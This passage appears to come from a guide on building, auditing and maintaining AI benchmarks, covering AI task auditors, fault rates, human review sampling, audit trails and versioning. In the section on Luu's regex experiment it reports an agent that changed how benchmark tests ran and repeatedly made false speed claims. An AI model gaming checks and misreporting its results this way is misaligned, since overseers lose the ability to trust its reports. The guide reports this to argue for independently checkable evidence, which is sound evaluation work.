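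Some cases depend on what the benchmark is meant to measure. A strict time limit is a fault if the benchmark tests whether a model can solve the task at all, but not if it tests whether the model can do so within an hour. The builder should apply the same rule to every model, because rerunning only a favoured model's failures would give it extra chances to pass.

Most builders don't have time to read every log, so they have to choose which ones to read. Abbas and colleagues, who maintain Inspect Evals, a public collection of more than 70 benchmarks, require contributors to read logs by hand when agents complete no tasks. Logs of successful runs are also worth reading, because the model may have found the answer online or copied it from the code history. An LLM can search the logs for such behaviour, but the builder must first calibrate it on human labels, as with any LLM judge.

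## Auditing every task with AI and human reviewers

Trial runs show which tasks models fail, but someone has to read those tasks to find out why, and a faulty task that models pass may go unnoticed. An AI auditor can read every task in a benchmark, often for less than a dollar each. Human reviewers can then focus on the tasks it flags and a random sample of the rest, to estimate how many faults the auditor missed.

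### How Auto Benchmark Audit works

Wang, Bianchi and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models*, describe an auditor called Auto Benchmark Audit. Given a benchmark's name and web address, it works like this:

1. One agent downloads the benchmark and writes a program that records where each task keeps its instructions, environment, grader and reference solution.
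2. A second agent opens those files and compares them. It looks for instructions that leave out something the grader requires, environments that block what the instructions ask for, and graders that reject right answers or accept wrong ones.
3. It gives each fault a severity of 1 (minor) or 2 (major). A task with no faults gets 0.
4. It cites the files that support each finding, explains how the fault could affect a score, and proposes a fix.

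To judge severity, the agent predicts how five competent developers would solve the task from its instructions alone. If the tests would reject most of their solutions, the task is faulty. A hard task with clear instructions gets a severity score of 0, because even a developer who fails it knows what to do.

One task in Terminal-Bench 2, a benchmark of command-line work, requires the model to set up QEMU, a program that emulates a computer, so that other programs can send it key presses. The test checks for a connection only at `/tmp/qemu-monitor.sock`, but the instructions don't mention this path, and QEMU offers several other ways to connect. The auditor rated the fault as major and suggested either stating the path or letting the test accept any working connection. Terminal-Bench 2's maintainers had independently fixed it.

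The auditor's static mode reads only a task's files, while its trajectory mode also reads records of models attempting the task, including the test output. Across eight benchmarks, trajectory mode found major faults in more tasks. On average, static mode rated only 53% of those faults as major. A builder who used static mode alone would therefore have missed or underrated almost half of them, though Wang and colleagues treat the overlap as a sign that static mode is robust. Static mode's advantage is that a builder can use it before running any models.

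Wang and colleagues ran the auditor on Claude Opus 4.7. A static audit cost about $0.60 per task, or $200 to $400 for a benchmark of 500 tasks.

### Faults in 34,285 tasks

Wang and colleagues used static mode on 168 benchmarks. Some appear in the release reports of leading models, and the others come from papers accepted at NeurIPS 2025, a machine learning conference. For large benchmarks they audited a sample, usually of 100 to 500 tasks. The auditor found at least one major fault in 8,819 of the 34,285 tasks, or 25.7%.

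| Field | Tasks audited | Major fault | Minor faults only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 3,060 | 13.2% | 8.1% |
| Coding | 5,041 | 14.1% | 14.2% |
| Retrieval | 2,210 | 17.1% | 21.1% |
| Agents and tool use | 3,337 | 20.6% | 20.3% |
| Multimodal | 8,330 | 24.7% | 13.3% |
| Science | 3,233 | 25.7% | 16.8% |
| Professional work | 1,160 | 38.4% | 24.4% |
| Medicine | 4,014 | 41.5% | 13.3% |
| Safety and alignment | 3,900 | 42.2% | 15.7% |
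| All | 34,285 | 25.7% | 15.1% |

Problems with the instructions made up 65% of major faults in mathematics and 69% in science. Software can easily compare a number or a multiple-choice answer with a stored one, so most faults are in the wording of the question. Some answer keys are also wrong. One question in MMMU-Pro, which tests models on images, asks what kind of building a painting was made for. The painting is Fra Angelico's *Annunciation* in a Florentine convent, but the answer key gives "royal palace".

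Grading caused most of the faults in retrieval (57%) and safety (51%), where benchmarks often need an LLM judge or a detailed rubric. Faulty environments were almost absent from mathematics and science but more common in benchmarks for agents, professional work and multimodal models.

Safety benchmarks vary widely in how many of their tasks have major faults, so the high overall rate doesn't describe a typical one. The auditor found major faults in 115 of 116 tasks in PrefCleanBench and 197 of 200 in BenchmarkCards, but in only 12 of 150 in DeceptionBench and 6 of 200 in SAGE-Eval. Leaving out PrefCleanBench and BenchmarkCards lowers the safety rate from 42% to 37%. When nearly every task in a benchmark has a major fault, the cause is probably something the tasks share, such as a grader, or a mismatch between the auditor's rules and the benchmark. Builders should check the shared parts first,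 because one repair may fix every task.

### How often the auditor is right

The best evidence comes from faults that Terminal-Bench 2's maintainers fixed without seeing the audit. They proposed changes to 22 tasks, four of which needed only routine repairs, such as more memory. Wang and colleagues divided the fixes to the other 18 into 21 separate issues. The auditor, running in trajectory mode on the older Claude Opus 4.6, identified the cause of 14 of these issues. Including three partial matches, the total was 17 (81%).

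It missed that leftover files made cheating possible in one task. In another task, the grader checks that a database hasn't changed, but the instructions don't forbid changing it.

The auditor reported 24 findings on the tasks that the maintainers changed. Fourteen matched a fix, which gives a strict precision of 58.3%. This is a lower bound on the share of correct findings, because a finding that matches no fix could still be a real fault that the maintainers overlooked. The auditor also flagged 11 tasks that the maintainers hadn't changed. Wang and colleagues checked seven of these by hand and judged eight of the 11 findings correct and one partly correct.

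They also checked samples of findings from other benchmarks:

| Findings checked | Number | Correct | Correct or partly correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Major, static mode, 12 well-known benchmarks | 56 | 73% | 91% |
| Minor, static mode, 12 well-known benchmarks | 30 | 63% | 83% |
| Major, trajectory mode, SWE-bench Verified | 25 | 92% | 96% |

A reviewer rejected one finding about a task that asks for sources about AI models. The auditor had objected that the answer key accepted only an individual's copy of a code repository, not the official one. The auditor cited exact lines of the grader, which shows that a detailed finding can still be wrong.

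The 25.7% is therefore the share of tasks that an AI flagged, which may differ from the share that are faulty. If f is the share of tasks flagged, P is the share of flagged tasks that are faulty, and R is the share of faulty tasks that the auditor flags, then

true share of faulty tasks = f × P / R

With P at 73% and no missed faults, the true share would be 0.257 × 0.73, or about 19%. If the auditor also missed a third of the faulty tasks, as it missed a third of the issues in Terminal-Bench 2, the share would be 0.188 / 0.667, or 28%. A quarter is a plausible estimate, but only because false alarms and missed faults happen to roughly cancel out. The estimate is also rough because P and R come from different modes and from benchmarks that may not resemble the other 150 or so. Both also describe individual findings instead of whole tasks.

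Static mode seems to miss many faults on some well-known benchmarks. It found major faults in 21 of SWE-bench Verified's 500 tasks (4.2%), whereas OpenAI's engineers found at least 82. On SWE-Bench Pro, it found them in 85 of 731 tasks (11.6%), compared with OpenAI's estimate of about 30%. Including minor faults raises static mode's figure to 31%, so some of the disagreement may be about severity.

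### Higher scores without the flagged tasks

Wang and colleagues report that removing flagged tasks, including those with minor faults, raised average scores by 9.9% on SWE-bench Verified and 9.6% on Terminal-Bench 2. The best system's score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 79.2% to 90.8%, or to 84.1% when they removed only tasks with major faults.

A higher score after removing flagged tasks doesn't prove that those tasks were faulty. Suppose a model passes 75 of 100 tasks, and an auditor flags 20 tasks, of which the model passed eight. Removing those 20 raises the score from 75% to 84% (67 of 80), whether they are broken or just hard.

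To address this objection, Wang and colleagues instructed the auditor not to count difficulty as a fault. They also checked whether trajectory mode, which can see that a model failed, was simply flagging failures. On most benchmarks it flagged many tasks that the model had passed, sometimes more than static mode did. Trajectory mode is therefore not just flagging failures, but a failed run could still make the auditor more likely to flag a task.

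They didn't compare flagged tasks with sound ones of equal difficulty. Matching tasks by how often models pass them wouldn't help, because removing any set with the same pass rate raises the score by the same amount. Difficulty would have to be measured another way, such as by how long a person needs for each task. Repairing the flagged tasks and running the models again would be a more direct test. If the models then passed many more of them, the faults probably caused the earlier failures.

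In the hand check, 23 of 25 major findings on SWE-bench Verified were correct. This is the strongest evidence that much of the rise on that benchmark is real, but the check didn't cover the minor faults, which account for more than half of the leading system's gain.

The changes in ranking are less convincing. After the removal, one system rose eight places on SWE-bench Verified and another fell eight. But fifth and fifteenth place were then less than one percentage point apart, and an unchanged system's score can vary by more than that between runs.

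Developers can also raise their own scores by choosing which flagged tasks to exclude. Wang and colleagues published the evidence for every finding so that others can challenge it. A builder can add some protection by setting the rule for removing tasks before checking how it affects any model's score.

### BenchGuard and what authors overlook

*Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (Tu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a slightly earlier auditor called BenchGuard. It puts a task's instructions, reference solution, grader and environment into a single prompt and asks a model to compare them in a fixed order. The model must then merge findings that one repair would fix and split those that need separate repairs. BenchGuard sorts faults into four classes with 14 subclasses.

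| Class | Subclasses | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Reference solution | 3 | It leaves out data that the instructions say to include |
| Grader | 5 | It looks for drug names, but the instructions ask for chemical structures written in a code called SMILES |
| Instructions | 3 | They name a different data file from the one the reference solution reads |
| Environment | 3 | A required software package is missing |

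The grader and instruction examples come from ScienceAgentBench, a set of 102 data-analysis tasks that experts had already reviewed in several rounds. BenchGuard found 12 faults in the benchmark, and ScienceAgentBench's developers confirmed all of them.

Tu and colleagues explain such oversights partly by "solution fixation". Someone who has written a solution becomes attached to it and stops noticing the choices it involved, which then seem too obvious to mention in the instructions. For example, a reference solution in BixBench, a biology benchmark, silently drops two samples. All five models that Tu and colleagues tried flagged this, but the experts who had reviewed the task didn't mention it, perhaps because they understood why someone might drop those samples. Tu and colleagues didn't test this explanation, but it fits the faults that experts later corrected in BixBench, since 21 of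 the 24 were in the instructions.

The same 24 issues provide an independent test of BenchGuard, because experts had corrected them without using it. The best single model, Claude Opus 4.6, identified 13, and the five models together identified 20. Auditing 50 tasks with all five models cost $14.38 and took less than 12 minutes. Wang and colleagues ran Auto Benchmark Audit on the same tasks with Opus 4.6 and found 15 issues, two more than BenchGuard found with that model. That difference is too small to show that either design is better.

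The five models also produced 272 findings that matched none of the experts' corrections. Tu and colleagues reviewed them in under an hour and judged most to be harmless or debatable. Twenty-four pointed to a strong contradiction, but many of these were duplicates, and together they involved five tasks. A person can therefore dismiss false alarms fairly quickly when each finding cites its evidence, though judging the serious ones takes longer.

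BenchGuard also reported 114 likely faults in 45 of the 200 ProgramBench tasks it audited. The maintainers confirmed some of these but didn't publish how many, so the audit doesn't yet give an error rate for ProgramBench.

### How quickly error detection is improving

Several newer models have since overtaken the ones used in both studies. *Verifying the Verifiers* (Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott, 2026) tracked AI error detection with CRED, a test that uses economics papers evaluating government policies. When a paper contained one error, the first reasoning models found it about 30% of the time. By February 2026 the best models found it about five times in six, and in July Codex 5.6 Sol reached 99%. The lowest price for finding half of the errors fell about 90-fold in a year.

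That progress probably carries over in part to benchmarks, since both jobs involve comparing a document's claims with its code and data. But the 99% detection rate on papers might not hold for benchmark tasks, where a fault may appear only when someone runs the grader. The detection rate also doesn't show how many false alarms the model raises.

In CRED, models found a smaller share of the errors when a paper contained more than one. A quickly built task can easily have several, so it makes sense to audit a task again after repairing it. The models' confidence ratings were also too unreliable to show when a person could skip the review, so a builder shouldn't treat a task as sound just because an AI auditor is confident about it.

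### Auditors from the builder's model family

If Claude both writes and audits a benchmark, the auditor might repeat the builder's mistakes. None of these studies compares auditors from the builder's model family with auditors from other families on an AI-built benchmark, but two related experiments give some idea of the risk.

In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) planted 150 errors in 30 outputs from Claude Opus 4.6 (code, tutorials and presentation scripts). Two reviews by Claude in fresh sessions found 42.7% of the errors, while one review by Claude and one by GPT-5.4 found 56.7%. However, the mixed pair didn't do significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, so the gain may have come from GPT-5.4 being a better reviewer rather than from using a different model family. A smaller model from a third company, Gemini 2.5 Flash, did no better than Claude.

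In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) paired 15 models from five families and measured how often both models in a pair accepted the same false statement. They used classifiers that read the models' internal activity, not their written answers. With one type of classifier, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false statements that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type, that share rose slightly.

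Their formula shows why the effect is so small. Let m₁ and m₂ be the shares of faults that two auditors miss, and ρ the correlation between their misses. The share that both miss is

m₁m₂ + ρ√(m₁(1−m₁)m₂(1−m₂))

Suppose the first auditor misses 20% of faults, and the builder can choose among four second auditors:

| Second auditor | Faults it misses | Correlation | Faults both miss |
|---|---|---|---|
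| Same family, equally good | 20% | 0.36 | 9.8% |
| Different family, equally good | 20% | 0.26 | 8.2% |
| Same family, better | 10% | 0.36 | 6.3% |
| Different family, worse | 40% | 0.26 | 13.1% |

In this example, a better auditor helps more than an unrelated one. The correlations come from true-or-false statements, so they may be higher when one model checks another's work.

Different models seem to detect different faults. In Tu and colleagues' study, only GPT-5.4 reported LLM judges that were too closely tied to one solution, while the Claude models reported the most problems with random variation. But part of the gain from using five models may come from auditing each task five times. Tu and colleagues didn't run one model five times for comparison.

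A builder with the budget for two audits should probably use the two strongest models available, choosing them from different families if the candidates are about equally good. The two models will still make some of the same mistakes, which is one reason for people to review tasks that neither model flagged.

### Dividing the work between AI and people

AI and people shared this work in the revision of SWE-Bench Pro. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) reports that two AI audits flagged 200 of the 731 tasks. The first compared each task's files and flagged 161. The second read the records of failed runs and flagged 54, including 39 that the first had missed.

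Twenty-three engineers, each working in a programming language they used professionally, then decided whether each flag was valid. This took 404 hours, or about two hours per flagged task. They rejected the flags on 45 tasks, most often because the auditor had wrongly flagged the instructions as giving away the solution.

When the instructions left out something the tests required, the engineers added it. They discarded most tasks with faulty tests and didn't rewrite instructions to match a wrong test. A second engineer, who hadn't seen the original task or the reference solution, then solved each repaired task from the new instructions. The engineers kept the repair only if that solution passed the tests.

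The revision also shows why unflagged tasks need attention. By the end of a final review of the whole benchmark, Dan and colleagues had edited 323 of the 531 tasks that neither audit had flagged. Many of these edits only changed grading files, for example to stop the harness from running unrelated tests. But the final review also added missing requirements to the instructions of 94 tasks, compared with 25 that the engineers had corrected because of a flag. Relying on the flags alone would have left these 94 gaps in place, though some may have been minor.

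Building on this, a reasonable division of labour for a new benchmark is:

1. An AI auditor reads every task, first in static mode and again after the trial runs.
2. Where possible, software tests each finding by running it.
3. People rule on every flagged task and decide whether to keep, repair or remove it.
4. People also review a random sample of the unflagged tasks, mixed in with the flagged ones so that they don't know which are which.

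The second step tests each suspected flaw with a solution whose correct grade is already known. *Veritas* (2026) uses this approach and also has a second agent try to refute each finding. On 36 of 106 DeepSWE tasks, the reference solution still got full marks after one block of its changes was removed. Some of those blocks may have been unnecessary, so a person should still check what was removed.

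People can judge such cases fairly consistently when the question is clear. In a different paper, also called *Verifying the Verifiers*, annotators judged whether a coding agent or a faulty task caused each of 158 failures. Their agreement was high (above 0.84, where 1 is perfect).

### What a clean sample can show

Suppose a draft has 500 tasks. The AI auditor flags 100, and reviewers find that 70 of these are faulty. They also review 60 of the 400 unflagged tasks, chosen at random, and find no faults.

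Some of the 400 unflagged tasks could still be faulty. If a share x of them is faulty, the chance that a sample of 60 contains no faulty task is about (1−x)⁶⁰, which is 4.6% for x = 5%. A clean sample would therefore be unlikely if much more than 5% of the unflagged tasks were faulty, but a rate just under 5%, or about 20 tasks, remains possible.

A quick approximation for the upper limit, at 95% confidence, is 3 divided by the number of tasks reviewed:

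| Tasks reviewed, none faulty | True rate could still be about |
|---|---|
| 30 | 10% |
| 60 | 5% |
| 150 | 2% |
| 300 | 1% |

If the reviewers instead found three faulty tasks in the sample of 60, the best estimate would be that 5% of the unflagged tasks are faulty, with a plausible range of about 2% to 14%. At 5%, the auditor would have missed about 20 faulty tasks among the 400 and caught roughly 70 of 90, or 78%. The builder could then improve the auditor's instructions, run it again on the unflagged tasks and draw a new sample.

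Reviewing the 100 flagged tasks and the sample of 60 would take 320 hours at two hours per task, compared with 1,000 hours for all 500. The AI audit would cost about $300.

The calculation assumes that reviewers catch every fault in the tasks they check. If they catch only 80%, the upper limit on the error rate after a clean sample of 60 rises from about 5% to about 6%. The limit also applies only to the unflagged tasks as a whole. If 20 of the 400 use an LLM judge, a sample of 60 will contain about three of them, which is far too few to show that the judge works. The builder should review extra tasks from any small group with its own grader or environment, and estimate that group's error rate separately.

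## Deciding when a benchmark is good enough for its use, and maintaining it

At $60 an hour, 320 hours of human review costs $19,200. Whether a builder should pay that for a 500-task benchmark depends on the decision that the score will inform. If the review lowers the chance of a wrong decision by Δ, and a wrong decision costs L, the review pays for itself when

Δ × L > cost of the review

A programmer who would lose $500 by picking the wrong coding assistant can't justify spending $19,200 on the review, even if it removed all risk of error. For a company that would lose $1 million, the review is worth its cost if it lowers that risk by 2 percentage points. Builders rarely know the possible loss or the reduction in risk precisely, but rough guesses are often enough to tell such cases apart.

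*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) also tells evaluators to decide why they are running an evaluation before they choose tasks or a scoring method. This guidance comes from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a body of nine countries and the European Union.

### Four uses of a score

| Use | Cost of an undetected error | Indispensable checks |
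|---|---|---|
| Private test of one's own tools | A worse tool, or hours spent on a prompt that doesn't help | A known right answer passes and a known wrong one fails |
| Early research probe | Weeks spent on a false lead, or a good idea dropped | The same, plus reading the logs behind any surprising result |
| Public leaderboard | Many misled buyers and researchers, and an error that is hard to take back | Varied correct solutions, an audit of every task, error bars and contamination checks |
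| Evidence for a release or safety decision | A dangerous model released without safeguards, or a safe one held back | All of these, plus the grader's error rates for the model in question, reviewed by people outside the team |

How much a fault in a benchmark matters depends on how the benchmark is used. Suppose a developer adds safeguards to any model that solves at least half of a set of tasks on dangerous skills, but a fifth of the tasks are impossible. A model that would solve 60% of the tasks if all were sound scores only 0.6 × 0.8 = 48%, so the developer doesn't add the safeguards. The same fault usually wouldn't change the order of models on a leaderboard.

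A safety test also depends on elicitation, which means adjusting the prompts and tools until the model performs as well as it can. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science warns that an evaluation can otherwise miss abilities that a model doesn't show under default settings. It also notes that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires model evaluations to demonstrate internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. Roughly, the test must be sound, its results must hold under real conditions, and others must be able to repeat it.

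People sometimes move a benchmark from one use to another without repeating the checks. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, added SWE-Bench Pro to its public dashboard before OpenAI's audit found many broken tasks in the benchmark. The center did so partly to "ground AI safety discussions", according to its *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*.

### The case for rough benchmarks

Edward Yang's *Why you should maintain a personal LLM coding benchmark* recommends collecting tasks from everyday work. Yang considers adding a task when a leading model fails it on the first attempt. One task came from agg, a program that turns terminal recordings into animated images. Yang wanted plain text instead, and the model's version didn't quite match agg's rules for when to start a new frame.

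Yang is content to vibe-code the tests. This is less risky here than it sounds, because each task's test can be checked in two basic ways with little extra work. It should reject the model's original failed attempt, and it should accept a right answer, which Yang gets by looking for a model or prompt that passes, partly to debug the test. Yang also knows the problems well enough to notice an odd result. Yang doesn't mind if models eventually solve every task, because that would mean they have become better at Yang's own work.

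Collecting only the tasks that a model fails biases the benchmark against that model. Suppose two models each solve 80% of a programmer's tasks, and each solves half of the tasks that the other fails. If the programmer uses the first model and saves its failures, the second will score 50% on the collection. The first has already failed every task in it, so it can score above zero only by solving some of them on a retry. The benchmark therefore favours the second model even though the two are equally good. The benchmark would be fairer for comparing two models that played no part in choosing the tasks.

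Greg Burnham and Tom Adamczewski of Epoch AI make a similar case for research benchmarks. Burnham suggests first trying a task by hand with a coding agent, then releasing a few of the harder tasks as a "trial balloon" while building the rest. If models solve them right away, the builder can switch to another project without having lost much. Adamczewski says academics tend to polish a benchmark in private for months. He would prefer that benchmarks be developed more like open-source software, which developers release early and keep improving.

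Their main argument is that a benchmark built slowly may be out of date by the time it is released. OpenAI reports that frontier models' scores on SWE-Bench Pro's public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. Adamczewski had the same problem with MirrorCode, because models could already solve many of the early tasks before its release. Burnham thinks a benchmark is useful even if models score 100% on it at release, because it replaces a vague impression of progress with a measurement.

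That is true only if the passes are real, so the builder of an early release still needs to test it on known answers. With ten tasks, these tests and reading all the logs take a day or so. Another drawback of developing in the open is that any published task can end up in training data. A builder can limit this risk by publishing the harness and a sample of tasks while keeping the rest private.

### Why published scores are hard to correct

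Ganhotra argues for a stricter rule, "no leaderboard without an audit trail". The trail should accompany the score and describe the manual review, the hidden requirements in the tests, the steps taken against leakage and the remaining uncertainty. In Ganhotra's example, an engineering director sees "70% on SWE-bench Verified" in a sales presentation and reorganises a team around the model without knowing that OpenAI, which created the benchmark, has stopped trusting it.

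Builders can't count on a later correction reaching such readers. Ganhotra points out that OpenAI and Anthropic both still report SWE-bench scores, with added footnotes about memorised tasks. The independent auditor who found unsolvable tasks in SWE-Bench Pro reported them to the benchmark's repository but got no reply, according to *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*.

Incentives partly explain why old benchmarks stay in use. San Joaquin, Gipiškis and colleagues (2025) argue in *Deprecating Benchmarks* that AI companies have little reason to abandon benchmarks on which they do well. Replacing a benchmark also interrupts the record of progress and can undermine earlier claims, and the people who built the old one may want to protect their work.

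Even a builder who corrects mistakes openly has trouble controlling how people use a benchmark's results. METR's time horizon is the length of task, measured in human working time, that a model completes half the time. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that correcting a statistical mistake lowered recent models' results by up to 20%. Two months earlier, METR (2026) had clarified that the measure is imprecise and is not the time an AI can work independently. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 was 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. Cutting that estimate by 20% would give 3 hours 51 minutes, which is well inside the interval. Someone who had quoted the whole interval would therefore have had little to correct, unlike someone who had quoted only the estimate.

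A builder can release a benchmark early and still follow Ganhotra's rule by publishing the draft tasks, the logs and the known faults, then waiting to publish a ranking until people have reviewed the tasks. Publishing a ranked table while calling the benchmark a draft is riskier, because people will copy the table without the label.

### Cheap claims and the cost to readers

*The benchmarkpocalypse* (Luu, 2026) shows how easily an agent can produce an impressive but false result, using an example that measures the speed of ordinary software rather than AI ability. Luu had GPT-5.6 Sol spend a month building FRE, a program that searches text for patterns, and told it not to tailor FRE to the benchmark. The agent reported that FRE was 1.4 times faster than a leading program written in Rust on rebar, a fairly comprehensive set of speed tests.

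Luu then tried FRE on tests from a different project, and it was ten times slower than the Rust program, not counting cases that took too long to finish. After Luu told the agent that a holdout existed, FRE got faster but was still 2.4 times slower there. The original claim was also wrong on rebar itself, because the agent had changed how the tests ran. Once Luu fixed this, FRE was 1.5 times slower. The agent later claimed again that FRE was faster, but in one test FRE had returned the number of matches without reading the text.

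Luu wrote the post quickly, warns that its numbers may contain more errors, and deliberately gave the agent little supervision. Still, this is close to vibe-coding a benchmark, because the same agent wrote the software, ran the tests and reported the result. An audit trail written by that agent could have repeated the false claim. Readers need evidence that someone other than the agent can check, such as the logs and the exact commands.

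Someone can generate a claim like this in seconds, while a reader may need minutes or hours to check it. Luu sees too many of these claims to investigate and now assumes that most are false in spirit unless there is some reason to trust them. This hurts careful builders too, because readers can't easily tell their work from the rest.

### What to publish with a score

*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) collected about 102,000 published results on 635 benchmarks and found that 96.5% lacked at least one basic detail needed to repeat the run, such as the temperature or the prompt. For 98.2% of the combinations of model and benchmark, only one party had reported a score. Where several organisations had reported the same measure, their results differed by more than the paper's 5% threshold in 51.9% of cases. Some of the missing details may be in the original reports, but a reader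 would still have trouble finding them.

An audit trail can be short. For the 120-task benchmark on honest progress reports described earlier, it might look like this (the figures are invented):

- **Version:** 1.1, with 112 tasks. The change log gives the reasons for removing eight.
- **Origin:** 70 tasks come from real coding sessions. Claude Opus 5.5 drafted the other 42, and one person edited them.
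- **Checks:** Every reference answer passes and every empty one fails. An AI auditor flagged 25 of the original 120 tasks. People reviewed all 25, removed eight, found minor faults in six and cleared 11. They also reviewed 30 of the other 95 at random and found no faults, so up to about 10% of the unflagged tasks could still be faulty.
- **Grader:** On 200 answers labelled by people, the LLM judge accepts 93% of the right ones and 9% of the wrong ones.
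- **Result:** The model passes 68 of 112 tasks (61%, with a 95% interval of 52% to 69%). Without the six tasks with known faults, it passes 67 of 106 (63%).

The list of faulty tasks matters as much as the second score, because it lets other people recalculate their own results. Ganhotra criticises OpenAI for publishing the overall finding of its SWE-Bench Pro audit without the labels for individual tasks. Benchmark maintainers should also publish their reasons for removing each task.

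Error bars should appear beside the score. *Exercises in benchmarking and evals, part 7* describes a link preview for Senior SWE-Bench that someone shared approvingly in a chat group. The preview ranked scores including 25.0% and 24.4%, although each configuration had been tested only once.

The trail should also record how many attempts the developer made. *The Leaderboard Illusion* reports that one company tested 27 private variants on Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard based on people's votes, and that companies could choose which scores to disclose. If 27 variants are equally good and their scores vary independently, the highest score will on average be about two standard deviations above the mean. Bjarnason and colleagues measured a 1.5-point variation between runs on SWE-bench Verified. With that variation, choosing the highest of 27 scores would add about 3 points.

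Ganhotra wants the same disclosures for companies' internal benchmarks. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.5 scored 73.1% on its internal Expert-SWE, compared with 68.5% for GPT-5.4, but revealed nothing about what the tasks contain or who checked them. A company can keep its tasks secret to protect them from contamination and still describe how it made and reviewed them.

### Keeping the scores comparable

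A finished benchmark changes as the software around its tasks changes, even if nobody edits the tasks. According to its *SWE-bench Verified* page, Epoch AI runs 484 of the benchmark's 500 tasks. The other 16 don't run reliably on its machines, typically because their tests need internet access or an old version of a project conflicts with the software it depends on. OpenAI used 477 tasks for GPT-5, and Anthropic used 489 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

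Leaving out 16 tasks could change a score by at most about 3 points, and Epoch expects a much smaller effect because models have solved 11 of the 16 before. Readers here know which tasks are missing, but if a harness counted broken tasks as failures without reporting it, the score would fall each time another task broke. A builder can find broken tasks by rerunning all the reference solutions and empty submissions regularly, perhaps monthly, and after every software update.

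Epoch also keeps a dated log of its changes. On February 12, 2026, it upgraded the scaffold, the environments and the token limits, and scores rose significantly. It called the result version 2.0.0, reran important models and removed older results from its default chart. By early March it had made three smaller updates. For each, it wrote in the log that it didn't expect scores to change, and it raised only the last digit of the version number. Basing the version number on whether scores are expected to change is a good rule for a new benchmark, though rerunning one model on a few tasks would test the expectation.

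A builder who saves every model's submissions can apply a repaired grader to them without running the models again. Changing the instructions or the environment requires new runs, which may be impossible for models that are no longer available, so it makes sense to group such changes into occasional major versions. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), one such update, increased the number of tasks from 170 to 228 and more than doubled the number that take a person at least eight hours. The upper end of the confidence interval for Opus 4.5's time horizon fell from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times, and METR separated the effect of the new tasks from that of the new software.

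### Lessons from Inspect Evals

Abbas and colleagues also describe their first eight months of maintaining Inspect Evals. Volunteers rewrote published benchmarks to run in a shared framework, then checked whether a leading model's score came within 5% of the original result. Mismatches were fairly common, often because the original authors hadn't published the exact model settings. Some of the original code also had bugs, so matching the published score didn't always mean the new version was correct.

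To save money, volunteers often tested only 10% to 20% of the tasks or spent at most $100. If the 5% limit means percentage points, a correct version that scores around 60% on 100 random tasks would fall outside that limit by chance about three times in ten. Comparing it with the original results on the same tasks would be more precise, which is another reason to publish results for each task.

The maintainers also had to repeat time-consuming manual tests whenever someone updated a benchmark. A coding agent can probably do much of this now, but the maintainers also had to decide which benchmarks deserved attention and whether a mismatch was an error.

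The project has since adopted stricter procedures. Inspect Evals' *Versioning and Changelog Policy* requires each change log entry to name the affected benchmark. Generality Labs' *inspect-evals 0.30.0* says that the project now accepts code only from approved contributors and asks others to report faults with logs that demonstrate them. Asking for logs is useful for any benchmark because they help a maintainer see whether the fault lies in the task or in the reporter's setup.

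### Held-back tasks and retirement

A public benchmark becomes less trustworthy as its tasks spread. OpenAI recommends protecting published files with a password and having developers filter their training data for canary strings, unusual pieces of text that mark a file as part of a benchmark. Both depend on other people's cooperation, so the builder should also hold back some tasks, chosen at random from the same pool as the public ones.

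Comparing the two groups can then reveal contamination. Suppose a new model passes 75% of 200 public tasks and 60% of 100 private ones. The 15-point difference has a standard error of √(0.75 × 0.25 / 200 + 0.6 × 0.4 / 100), or 5.8 points, so chance alone is unlikely to explain it. If older models did equally well on both groups, exposure to the public tasks is the most likely cause.

Private tasks also need protection during testing, because running them on a company's servers reveals them to that company. Abbas and colleagues found no standard way to give outsiders access to private tasks without this exposure. An independent body could hold the data. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* describes a programme of this kind at the US standards agency NIST, which will start with models that handle both images and text.

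Eventually the builder has to repair the benchmark or retire it. San Joaquin and colleagues suggest removing leaked tasks or correcting a limited number of wrong answers, but retiring the whole benchmark if the ability it tests no longer matters or its basic assumptions no longer hold. They recommend planning for this at the start and naming a contact person. A retirement notice should appear in the same place as the benchmark and include an alternative and guidance on interpreting past scores. Epoch still runs SWE-bench Verified but labels it "Flawed", so the warning at least appears next to the results.

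### Acceptance checklist

The checks follow the order of the work. "Shared" means every use except a private test, and "public" means a leaderboard, a release decision, or a safety decision.

| Item | Evidence that would satisfy it | Needed for |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | A sentence that names the decision and the score, or difference in scores, that would change it | All |
| Ability and coverage | A definition, the results that would count against it, and a list of situations with tasks for each | Public |
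| Origins | A record of which person or model wrote each task, reference solution and grader | Shared |
| Environment | The reference solution passes repeatedly in a clean container | All |
| Basic grading | Logs in which known right answers pass, and empty and known wrong answers fail | All |
| Fair grading | At least one correct solution per task that differs from the reference and passes | Public |
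| Instructions | A reader who hasn't seen the tests can list everything they require | Public |
| LLM judge, if there is one | Its acceptance rates for right and wrong answers, measured on human labels that the builder didn't use to write its prompt | Shared |
| Trial runs | Notes on the logs of surprising results that separate model failures from setup failures | Shared |
| Precision | Repeated runs, and error bars smaller than the difference that matters | Public |
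| Audit | AI findings for every task, a human ruling on each flag, and an upper limit on errors from a random sample of the rest | Public |
| Contamination | Scores on public and held-back tasks, side by side | Public |
| Elicitation | A record of the prompts, tools and budgets tried, and the effect of each | Safety decisions |
| Independent review | The grader's error rates for the model in question, from a random sample of its passes and failures that outsiders have checked | Safety decisions |
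| Publication | An audit trail, a version number and a list of faulty tasks beside the scores | Public |
| Maintenance | A named contact, a change log, the date of the next rerun and a written rule for retirement | Public |
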